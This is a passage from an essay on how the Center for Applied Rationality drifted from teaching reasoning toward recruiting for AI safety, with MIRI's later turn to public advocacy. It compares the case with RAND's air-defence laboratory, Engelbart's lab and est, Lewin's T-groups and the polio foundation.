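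CFAR's work with MIRI's researchers went better, because the staff could sometimes see whether an exercise helped with a research problem. A version of Focusing, an introspective technique taken from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin, became respected there because it had contributed to concrete progress. This fits the rest of her explanation, since teaching improved only where results came back reasonably fast.

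### Internal double crux

Salamon's main example was *internal double crux*, an exercise she had developed herself. It adapts double crux for one person, who looks for the point on which two parts of their mind disagree. Someone might accept in the abstract that AI could kill everyone and still instinctively expect to retire at 65. The person voices each side in turn, including on whether a word like "AI" refers to anything real, until they reach a view that both sides can accept. CFAR ran a roughly 90-minute session called "internal double crux on AI risk".

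Salamon had taken the idea for the exercise partly from the way mathematicians read a textbook. A reader may check a proof and find it sound but still not see why the theorem has to be true, so she argues with herself until it becomes obvious. The method doesn't favour any particular conclusion, and Salamon had meant it to improve people's reasoning. But she gave it a prominent place in the workshops for programmers and the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, in significant part because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

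She came to suspect that the articulate side of the mind often overpowered the other, even when it was mistaken. A man she calls Bob had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he no longer worried much about burning out, and he returned to the work. He burnt out again about a year later. She had several similar stories on different subjects, and concluded that people often used the technique to convince themselves of things they already wanted to believe.

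Choosing exercises by how many people they persuade can go wrong even if the teachers are sincere. In an invented example, a hundred participants doubt that AI is dangerous, sixty for bad reasons and forty for good ones, perhaps a real gap they have noticed in a particular argument. Exercise A is simply persuasive and convinces 70 per cent of each group. Exercise B helps people examine their reasons, and convinces 80 per cent of those with bad reasons and 10 per cent of those with good ones.

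| | Bad reasons for doubt (60) | Good reasons for doubt (40) | Total persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise A | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Exercise B | 48 | 4 | 52 |

Exercise B corrects more mistakes than A and causes far fewer, but an organisation that keeps whichever exercise persuades more people will keep A. To choose B, the staff would have to look at people's reasons as well as their conclusions, and accept that some doubters should leave still doubting.

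Salamon's description did not match one former student's experience. The student remembered instructors telling participants to be open to either outcome and to let their less verbal side express itself in its own way, often through mental pictures. The student valued the exercise because it taught them to listen to that side. They asked whether Bob was typical, and said they would be surprised if he was.

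Salamon is the best available source on why she put the exercise in the curriculum. Her claim that it often damaged people's judgement is less reliable, because it rests on a handful of stories. Someone who has burnt out once may well do so again whether or not they do the exercise.

### What CFAR's defenders replied

Several readers thought the post too gloomy. One, who knew the European workshops, thought CFAR had got "quite far" and worried that people would remember the post as an account of how it had failed. This reader particularly admired the balance of the workshops, because in human reasoning one fault can compensate for another. People underestimate how long a project will take, which makes it look too attractive, but they also care too little about distant rewards, which has the opposite effect. A course that corrected only the first fault could make its students' decisions worse.

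The same reader blamed some of CFAR's difficulties on the San Francisco Bay Area, where money and influence go to people who are good at persuasion. Such an area might benefit from rationality teaching but still be a bad place to develop it. Salamon agreed that this had a big effect.

She also listed what she saw as CFAR's achievements. She thought workshops had made people more reflective and better able to choose for at least a workshop's four days, and often to a lesser degree for several months. She also credited them with introducing many people who were glad to have met. She guessed that CFAR had helped the effective altruism movement keep caring about truth while it grew quickly, though she was unsure even of the direction of that effect. She still valued particular classes, including Inner Simulator, goal factoring and Focused Grit, in which participants spend five minutes trying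 to solve a problem before they call it impossible.

A former employee, who writes as Unreal, thought that slow feedback might have been unavoidable. If the training takes ten years to produce results in some people, CFAR could not have seen those results sooner, however diligent it was. There might also have been few suitable people to find. This is a fair defence of the staff, but it makes it harder to prove that the training works, since a programme with no effect would look the same for ten years.

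Another reader had repeatedly asked people at CFAR how they expected their work to produce its intended results, but never got a clear answer. Salamon did not recall much planning for long-term failure. The staff had discussed what to do if the money ran out or if they could not get a particular workshop to work, but not what to do if the workshops succeeded and the training still made little difference to the problems it was meant to address.

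Her list of achievements is compatible with her criticisms, because most of the achievements concern friendships, habits and a community. These could easily have led people into AI safety, as the recruitment evidence suggests they did, even if CFAR never found a reliable way to improve anyone's thinking about AI.

### Memory and its limits

Salamon wrote that she had wanted control of CFAR for the sake of AI safety, and that she had favoured an exercise because it persuaded people. No budget or survey could have shown these motives. Her account is also more credible because she was admitting to faults, which people seldom invent. But LessWrong readers tend to admire those who confess mistakes. She also had some reason to draw a sharp contrast with the past, because the week she wrote, she was involved in an experimental workshop designed to avoid the faults she described.

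Hindsight is a greater worry, because once CFAR had stopped its regular workshops, it was easy to pick out the decisions that seemed to lead there. But older documents support her on the main point. The lawyer predicted the feedback problem in December 2016, before CFAR began the workshops for programmers.

Ben Pace made a related complaint in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session with CFAR's staff on LessWrong. He feared that CFAR had in some ways given up on the goals of science, because the staff were exploring their own minds without writing down findings that others could check. He was troubled that Smith, who had left by then, had seemed puzzled when someone asked for independent evidence that a mental technique had changed his life. A former employee replied that Smith's approach had met resistance inside CFAR and that the staff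 had argued about it for quite a while.

Adam Scholl of CFAR replied that its work was more about helping to create scientists than doing science. His example was circling, a group exercise in which people pay close attention to their own and others' feelings. CFAR had spent a good deal of time on it. Scholl explained that researchers' early hunches are often hard to put into words, and that many promising people seemed bad at sensing what was going on in someone else's mind. But he acknowledged that CFAR had for a while employed a few people who seemed to him interested in circling "for its own sake". This is a small, clear case of goal displacement, and a staff member described it while CFAR was still running workshops.

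In the same session, Salamon was more cheerful than she would be in 2022, saying that a good number of AI safety scientists credited CFAR in part for their habit of producing knowledge that others could build on. She may have been more candid later, or gloomier because CFAR had stalled in the meantime. The older documents don't show which, but they do show that people were discussing weak feedback and unchecked techniques well before the workshops stopped. They don't support her account of internal double crux, which depends on her memory.

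Her account also leaves out most of the people involved, as she pointed out. She had not consulted most of her former colleagues and found it less awkward to describe her own part in bad outcomes than theirs. As a result, Salamon's choices explain nearly everything in her account. Galef and Smith might tell it differently, since they had wanted a neutral organisation from the start.

### CFAR since 2020

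CFAR changed its routine after the pause of 2020. In the autumn of 2022 it held four somewhat experimental workshops in Czechia, which it counts as its first mainline workshops since the lockdowns. By then, Salamon was trying out smaller events where participants would study or build something in the outside world. She wanted to move away from teaching people to reshape their habits according to a preset plan.

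CFAR's revival began in 2025, when staff member Davis Kingsley noticed that a summer camp was looking for sessions and thought that CFAR's material might suit it. The idea grew into a mini-workshop that June. A full workshop in November opened a pilot programme that combines the best of the classic classes with new ones. CFAR judged that the workshop had gone "quite well" and scheduled two more for 2026.

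Alongside its year-end fundraiser, CFAR (2025) published a series of posts explaining what it had changed its mind about and what it was keeping. The main post, *What's going on at CFAR?*, invites readers to look closely at how the staff work and offer advice, and only secondarily to donate.

In the discussion that followed, Salamon said she wanted CFAR to exist mainly to develop "a particular angle on rationality practice". She compared this to opening a bar where the right musicians might meet when jazz was about to emerge. Staff, volunteers and outsiders would try techniques on one another and combine what they found.

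This sounds more like the organisation that Galef and Smith joined in 2012 than the one Salamon announced in 2016. CFAR has explained the change publicly this time, so donors can judge it for themselves. But CFAR has no obvious way to tell whether its work is good apart from participants' enjoyment, which is the signal Salamon blamed for misleading it before. Inviting outsiders to criticise the work may help if some of them are hard to please.

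### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI changed course more decisively. It had started several new lines of research in 2017, and the workshops for programmers recruited engineers partly to staff them. At the end of 2020 it told supporters that this research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main effort. Some of the recruits CFAR had helped find had therefore gone into work that MIRI soon gave up on, though CFAR could not have known this when it counted them.

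In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would come before technical research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. It had also noticed that the public and policymakers had become much more willing to discuss the danger since ChatGPT's release. It would therefore try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

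This was a full pivot, because MIRI published its reasons, named the work that would lose priority, and kept its underlying aim of making the arrival of such AI turn out well. The announcement came months after the first steps. Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs in *Time* magazine in March 2023, and MIRI had begun to shift its attention to the public that year. Salamon's aim for CFAR, by comparison, had gone largely unannounced for four years.

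In 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which studied the basic theory of how an intelligent system reasons and makes decisions. This was a bigger loss to the research than any rationality camp had caused. The team included Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI had hired after the 2015 Summer Fellows programme. The team's members planned to continue independently, but MIRI had openly given up a line of research that grew out of its original purpose.

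MIRI's new work also has a feedback problem. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. MIRI can count copies sold within weeks, but it may wait years to learn whether the book has brought governments any closer to a halt.

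## Research groups in other fields that moved into training or new goals

Research groups took up training or changed their goals decades before the Singularity Institute existed, and enough time has passed to see what became of their research. The closest match is a 1950s laboratory at the RAND Corporation, because RAND also eventually moved the training into a separate nonprofit.

### RAND's air-defence laboratory

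RAND, a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, did long-range research for the US Air Force. In August 1950 the psychologist John Kennedy, then a consultant there, pointed out the need to study how people behave in systems of people and machines. RAND opened its Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951. By October the laboratory employed Kennedy, two more psychologists (William Biel and Robert Chapman) and a mathematician, Allen Newell. These dates come from *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history.

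Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, wrote that analysts predicting how well a military system would work usually allowed for human weakness with a "degradation factor", in effect a discount on the machines' performance. The laboratory wanted a theory of man-machine systems instead. It started from the idea that people who want to reach a goal, and who learn how far they have fallen short, will change how they work until they reach it.

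To test this, the staff built a copy of an air-defence radar station in a room behind a billiard hall. *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a company history by a long-serving employee, reports that a two-hour exercise took over a million calculations. The first radar screens were lit boxes in which a printed sheet of aircraft positions advanced every thirty seconds. The first crew, 28 college students, ran the station between February and June 1952. They coped even as the experimenters kept making the air raids harder. By Baum's account, they did better than the Air Force professionals the researchers had observed.

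Chapman reported that the crews in the four experiments increased the load they could handle several fold. They learned to tell important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it. He said they improved because they had practised under realistic conditions and found out how they had done. The psychologists saw this as the beginning of a theory, while the Air Force saw a way to train crews.

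The laboratory briefed the Air Defense Command in August 1952, and the command agreed to supply its own men for the next experiment. The men became very absorbed in the experiment. Baum writes that one officer broke his leg stepping off a platform and returned the next day in a cast because, he said, the others couldn't get along without him. Fourteen officers from headquarters, including a major general, came to watch. In May 1953 a joint study group recommended that the command adopt the training. The group had instructions to consider other contractors, or the Air Force itself, for the job. It concluded that only RAND had the knowledge to make the training available soon enough, but it thought RAND's part might be temporary.

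The contract of August 1953 gave RAND $1.2 million over fourteen months, and the whole laboratory went to work on the field programme. It ran two more experiments in 1954. According to Marzocco, one introduced newly hired staff to the work, and the other, which lasted only two weeks, taught Air Force officers how to use the training. So two of the laboratory's four experiments served the training programme at least as much as the theory.

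#### From training to programming

In 1955 the Air Force asked RAND to take over the programming for SAGE, a network of computers it was building to process radar data and help direct fighter aircraft. This work was further from psychology than RAND's training project, but that project had given RAND a knowledge of both air defence and computers that no other contractor had.

Marzocco records that RAND's management and trustees felt the work "would conflict with RAND's primary purpose" but accepted it because nobody else was available and national defence was at stake. But M. O. Kappler, who represented RAND in the talks, told Baum's team that when the Air Force asked whether RAND would do it, "I thought about two seconds and said, 'Yes, of course!'" Baum dates that meeting to 2 April 1955. Marzocco says the general in charge first telephoned RAND's president on 7 April and the meeting took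 place from 20 to 22 April. Marzocco's dates are probably right, because they were recorded the following year and Baum's a quarter of a century later.

The laboratory had fewer than six people in the autumn of 1951. By 1956, Baum writes, about a thousand were working on training and SAGE, more than in the rest of RAND. That October, RAND's trustees voted to form a new nonprofit, the System Development Corporation (SDC), which took over the contract on 1 December 1957 with nearly 1,800 staff. Marzocco forecast that 700 technical people would be working on training and 800 on SAGE programs by the end of 1957. RAND's training work had led it into SAGE programming, which was already the larger business.

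The RAND case is hard to classify as either drift or strategy. Officials considered every large step, and the trustees recorded their misgivings, but each time they were deciding about the next contract. Nobody seems to have decided in 1953 that a small psychology laboratory should become a company of 1,800 people. Officials entered the training work expecting that it might be temporary, and two years later the SAGE decision made the project permanent.

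RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, explained the split by saying the division's activities were "increasingly outside the scope of RAND's primary function". The Singularity Institute gave much the same reason in 2011 for moving its camps out. RAND made that decision about three years after its first training contract, and the institute about three months after its first camp. The institute also had much less money at stake, because it had no multimillion-dollar offers to run camps.

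#### What became of the theory

This turned out well for RAND as a whole. It kept its role as a research adviser, and its volume for the fiftieth anniversary of its Air Force work has a chapter on the training programme alongside those on space and nuclear strategy. The laboratory had less success with its main scientific question, which was still open five years after the last experiment. In 1957 Chapman reported "some progress" towards a theory of man-machine systems, but he had still to find out how general or valid it was. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959) describes the training principles as "off-the-top" findings and presents the simulation methods as a way to keep studying how organisations adapt.

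SDC had plenty of psychologists who could have worked on it. In 1959 its human factors department employed 110 people with doctorates in psychology, mostly to produce and run training. In a January 1957 memo to technical staff, preserved with Marzocco's history, Biel and Kappler described the division's duties as mainly "development, implementation and production". Staff could apply for money to do research outside the contract, but their department had to be able to spare them, and Biel and Kappler warned that funds would be small for some time.

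Training had displaced the research for about four years when, in 1958, SDC started a research programme with fees it had saved from its Air Force work, including the training. One of the projects, Leviathan, put live subjects into a large simulated organisation to study how groups make decisions, which was close to Kennedy's original subject.

The air-defence studies convinced Newell that information processing is the central activity in organisations, according to the IEEE Computer Society. He had programmed the simulated air raids, and he became interested in whether a computer could think. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* recounts that he and Herbert Simon conceived one of the first artificial intelligence programs in December 1955. This was probably the laboratory's most important contribution to science, although Newell had moved on to other work by then.

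The exercises closely resembled the job, and crews learned how they had performed as soon as an exercise ended, advantages that CFAR's training has never had. But no Soviet bombers ever came, so nobody found out whether the training would have helped in a real attack.

### Engelbart's laboratory and est

Douglas Engelbart's goal was closer to the Singularity Institute's idea of rationality. He wanted to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems, including humanity's most pressing ones, by developing computers and ways of working together. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) received funding in 1963. He later named it the Augmentation Research Center.

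His staff used the tools they were building for their own work and improved them as they went, a method he called bootstrapping. They invented the mouse, and in December 1968 they gave a famous demonstration of a system for writing, editing and organising work on a screen. The laboratory then had about 30 people, and according to the Computer History Museum it had 50 at its peak.

In 1972 some of the laboratory's members took up est (Erhard Seminars Training), an intensive self-improvement course that Werner Erhard had launched in October 1971. The laboratory began to decline at around the same time. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), which draws on the laboratory's electronic archive, gives dates that make it hard to blame est for the decline.

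| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970–71 | Several of the laboratory's veterans leave for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) |
| 13 January 1972 | A senior researcher reports that outsiders regard the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke" |
| 25 January 1972 | Engelbart launches compulsory discussion groups |
| May–June 1972 | One group looks into est, and a member takes the course and recommends it |
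| 1974 | The laboratory's main sponsor stops its funding |
| 1977 | SRI sells the project to a company, Tymshare |

SourceWatch's *Douglas Engelbart* dates the transfer to Tymshare to 1978, but that does not change the order of events. Staff had been leaving for at least a year, and the laboratory's reputation was already suffering, before anyone there took up est. Est therefore did not start the trouble, though it could have made it worse between 1972 and 1974.

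#### The network service

Much of the trouble came from the information centre that Engelbart volunteered in 1967 to run for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The laboratory's main sponsor, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), was building the network. Engelbart's offer displeased his staff. Most users wanted a reference library, but he wanted them to adopt his system and become the next, larger group on which to develop it.

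Richard Watson, who reported the "joke", wrote in October 1973 that the centre's priorities had often come second to the laboratory's broader goals. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the centre, complained that her colleagues treated it as a "foster child". Watson also saw a technical problem, because the centre's users needed stable software and researchers needed to keep changing that same software. A rationality workshop that is also meant to test new techniques has a milder version of this problem, since people who have paid $3,900 may not want to be experimental subjects.

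#### From discussion groups to seminars

The discussion groups, known as PODs, were Engelbart's attempt to develop the staff and the organisation together. Everyone had to attend a meeting of at least two hours a week. One group talked about raising children, philosophies of life and the drug trade. Others complained that roles and goals were unclear, and that Engelbart "goes off in a corner and hatches ideas". Several people felt that the laboratory was doing more and more service work and less research.

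After three months the groups assessed themselves. Some thought the experiment very successful and others wanted to end it. Walter Bass, who chaired the organising committee, wrote in July that "we don't know what the hell is going on". By then he had taken the est course and told his colleagues that its theory had much in common with the laboratory's own. Engelbart offered to pay half the $150 fee for anyone who wanted to go. This would have come to only $3,750 if all 50 people had accepted, so any harm est did to the research was not mainly financial.

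The archive contains little about what happened next, so Bardini and Friedewald rely on Jacques Vallée's *The Network Revolution* (1982), which tells the story as fiction with the names changed. In Vallée's version, the converts pressured their colleagues to attend until a few essential people refused. He stood by the account in a 1996 interview, and other former staff also vividly remembered the episode. Some people gave up research and moved to communes.

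Bardini and Friedewald then interpret the story using René Girard's theory of how crowds pick scapegoats, and treat Vallée's exaggerations as clues to what really happened. A fictionalised source is too weak to support this reading. Their own research also shows that some of the key researchers at PARC had taken the est course too, which is a good reason not to blame est too heavily. PARC was becoming a leader in personal computing at the time, and Alan Kay, one of its best-known researchers, thought the loose Californian atmosphere had helped.

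Engelbart had always aimed to change people as well as machines, so the PODs were not obviously outside his mission. He could have defended them as Salamon defended CFAR, by arguing that a group working on a hard problem needs to think and cooperate well. But neither he nor the committee had a way to tell whether the meetings improved the research.

In a memo of November 1973, Donald Wallace, a member of staff, suggested that fuzzy goals and apparently indecisive management could produce the "creative frustration" that leads to a breakthrough. People can use this reasoning to explain away almost any failure, because confusion then counts as evidence that the method is working.

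Engelbart's research outlasted his laboratory. The software went to Tymshare and then to McDonnell Douglas, and gradually fell out of use. But engineers at PARC, several of whom had worked for him, redesigned his ideas to be easier to use, and historians now regard his system as a forerunner of hypertext on the web. Engelbart might not have considered this outcome a success, because he wanted a demanding tool for skilled users.

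### From Lewin's workshop to personal growth

The PODs had a precedent in encounter groups, in which people talk frankly about themselves and one another. Engelbart had taken part in these groups, which grew partly out of the work of the psychologist Kurt Lewin.

Lewin directed a centre for research on groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Kurt Lewin*, an archived encyclopedia entry, a Connecticut state commission telephoned in 1946 to ask for help finding an effective way to combat religious and racial prejudice. Lewin set up a workshop in the town of New Britain and treated it as an experiment in how to bring about change.

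According to ATD's *Memories of HRD*, participants there had intended to summarise the day's subjects but ended up discussing what was blocking the conversation, such as tension, frustration and accusations of prejudice. Lewin and his colleagues Ronald Lippitt, Kenneth Benne and Leland Bradford developed this into the training group, or T-group, in which about ten people learn how groups work by observing and discussing their own behaviour as a group.

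According to Eastman School of Music's *Growth and Development*, Lewin and his colleagues were excited by the workshop's success and planned a series of T-groups for the next summer. Lewin died in February 1947, before the series began. The other three found money for a new institute, the National Training Laboratories (NTL), with help from the US Office of Naval Research. They held the first session in Bethel, Maine, a village the staff chose for its remoteness and slower pace, according to NTL-PSC.

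The method made it easy for the organisers to drift away from the problem. A group that discusses itself always has something to talk about, and its members can tell by the end of the day that they have learned something. Finding out whether anyone in Connecticut had become less prejudiced would have taken much longer. Since a T-group needs no outside subject, the organisers could also offer it to people who had never thought of working on race relations.

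NTL's own history mentions courses at Bethel that fostered personal development and others on organisational and community change. According to *NTL Institute for Applied Behavioral Science*, NTL's later interests included work-life balance and managing rapid change. They also included diversity, which is close to what the Connecticut commission had asked about. T-groups also spread to business education. In *A Brief History of T-Groups*, Batista (2018) writes as a former teacher of a Stanford business school course that students call "Touchy Feely", in which T-groups are the main unit.

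NTL's turn towards personal growth is harder to date than RAND's turn to training, because no document like a signed contract marks it. It is also hard to tell how much Lewin's death contributed, since he had connected the research with the teaching. If he had lived, he might have kept NTL closer to his original questions or led the change himself.

The research did not depend on NTL, because the researchers had a university to work in. Shortly after Lewin died, his centre left MIT for the University of Michigan and became one of the two branches of the Institute for Social Research there. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Kurt Lewin* credits the centre with continuing influence. This is the most encouraging precedent for the separation of MIRI from CFAR, although in this case the research centre came first and the training institute developed alongside it.

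### The polio foundation after the vaccine

The last case involves no training. It is useful as a contrast, because the organisation changed its goal after reaching it.

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to defeat polio. Millions of people gave it small sums, often a dime. By 1954, according to PBS, it was collecting nearly half of all donations to health charities, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer. According to the March of Dimes' own history, it spent 17 years funding vaccine research while volunteers helped patients. Jonas Salk's vaccine came into use in 1955.

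This left the foundation with a famous annual appeal, thousands of volunteers and a mostly solved problem. The sociologist David Sills studied it at this point. In a review of Sills's 1957 book, *The Volunteers*, Anderson called it the first intensive sociological study of this kind of voluntary organisation. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research and the American Institute of Public Opinion supported the work. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* sums up the question the foundation faced: what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job?

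The foundation took on birth defects and arthritis in 1958. In January 1960 it opened its first centre for the study of birth defects, at the Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio. It continued to help polio patients and urge people to get vaccinated. It officially became the March of Dimes in 1979, and VCU Libraries describe its present work as improving the health of mothers and their children.

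This is goal succession. Sills published his book before the foundation announced its new goals, so he could not have shaped his account to fit them. Very few other sources on these cases have that advantage.

The foundation may have looked for a new disease partly to justify its existence, since it could have closed down after its success. But the change did little harm to the original work, because a polio vaccine already existed by 1960, when the foundation was raising money for birth defects. The foundation also named its new targets in its appeals, so people who cared only about polio could stop giving.

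These cases do not show whether the Singularity Institute was right to take up rationality training, which it did when its own problem was far from solved. When MIRI later turned to public communication, it gave up a method it thought would fail but kept its aim, so this was not goal succession either.

### The cases side by side

| Group | Original goal | What pulled it away | Who paid | What became of the original research |
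|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Systems Research Laboratory | A theory of how people and machines work together | A customer who wanted the training, then programming | US Air Force | Unfinished in 1957; SDC began related research in 1958 |
| Engelbart's laboratory | Better human problem-solving through computers and new ways of working | Service work for the ARPANET; internal conflict; interest in personal development | Mainly ARPA; Engelbart offered half of staff's est fees | Funding ended in 1974; engineers at PARC developed the ideas |
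| Lewin's group | Understanding groups and reducing prejudice | A teaching method with quick, visible effects | Office of Naval Research, at the start of NTL | Continued at the University of Michigan |
| Polio foundation | Defeating polio | Success | Millions of small donors | Produced a vaccine |
| Singularity Institute | AI with safe goals | Too few people able and willing to do the research | Donors, then also workshop fees | Grew after the split; lost priority to public communication in 2024 |

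RAND's laboratory is the clearest example of researchers moving into training because of money. The Air Force offered a contract, and the laboratory's staff stopped most of their theoretical work to fulfil it. The Singularity Institute had no such customer in 2011. It paid for its first camps out of a small general budget and arranged to give them away the same summer. Dependence on income therefore explains the institute's move into training much less well than RAND's, although the outcomes were similar.

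Lewin's group is closer to the institute on this point. The people who ran the first T-groups believed in them, and the money came later. Salamon's account of how CFAR chose its classes would probably sound familiar to anyone who had run a T-group. CFAR also spent a good deal of time on circling, which closely resembles an encounter group.

However, these cases don't help assess the institute's main defence. It taught rationality partly to find researchers, and hired several people who came through the training. RAND was not training radar operators in order to recruit them as psychologists, and the polio foundation was not training anyone. Engelbart's PODs are the closest parallel, but they were for people he already employed. The precedents show how training can grow and what it can displace. CFAR's own alumni are much better evidence on whether training can also bring in enough researchers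 to make up for the loss.

How much research is lost also depends on whose work one counts. RAND as a whole lost little, but its Systems Research Laboratory gave up most of its programme for several years. Engelbart's laboratory did not survive, though his field flourished. If MIRI's own research shrank while people CFAR had trained did good research elsewhere, someone who cares about AI safety in general might be content, but a donor who had given specifically to MIRI might not be.

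### Why four cases prove little

This section includes all four groups because they changed. A laboratory that runs a good summer course for thirty years and carries on with its research may get a line in an annual report, but people rarely write its history.

Published histories can greatly overstate how often taking up training harms a group's research. Suppose that 100 research groups take up training and the research suffers in 20 of them. Historians write about 10 of those 20, because a decline makes a good story, and about 4 of the other 80. Harm would then appear in 10 of the 14 histories (71 per cent), although the true rate is 20 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the bias is surely in this direction, and adding more famous cases would not remove it.

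The four cases are not fully independent. Engelbart's groups drew on a movement that Lewin's colleagues had helped to start, and the Singularity Institute developed in the same part of California as est and the PODs. If these groups were all prone to self-improvement, local culture may be part of the reason, and a physics laboratory in another region might have behaved differently.

The quality of the evidence also varies. RAND's contracts and memos date from the time, but SDC itself published Baum's book. The most damaging claims about est depend on a fictionalised memoir, and much of the history of NTL comes from organisations that teach or celebrate T-groups. A fairer comparison would start with a complete list, such as every laboratory the Air Force was funding in 1951, and follow all of them, including those that took up training and continued their research as before.
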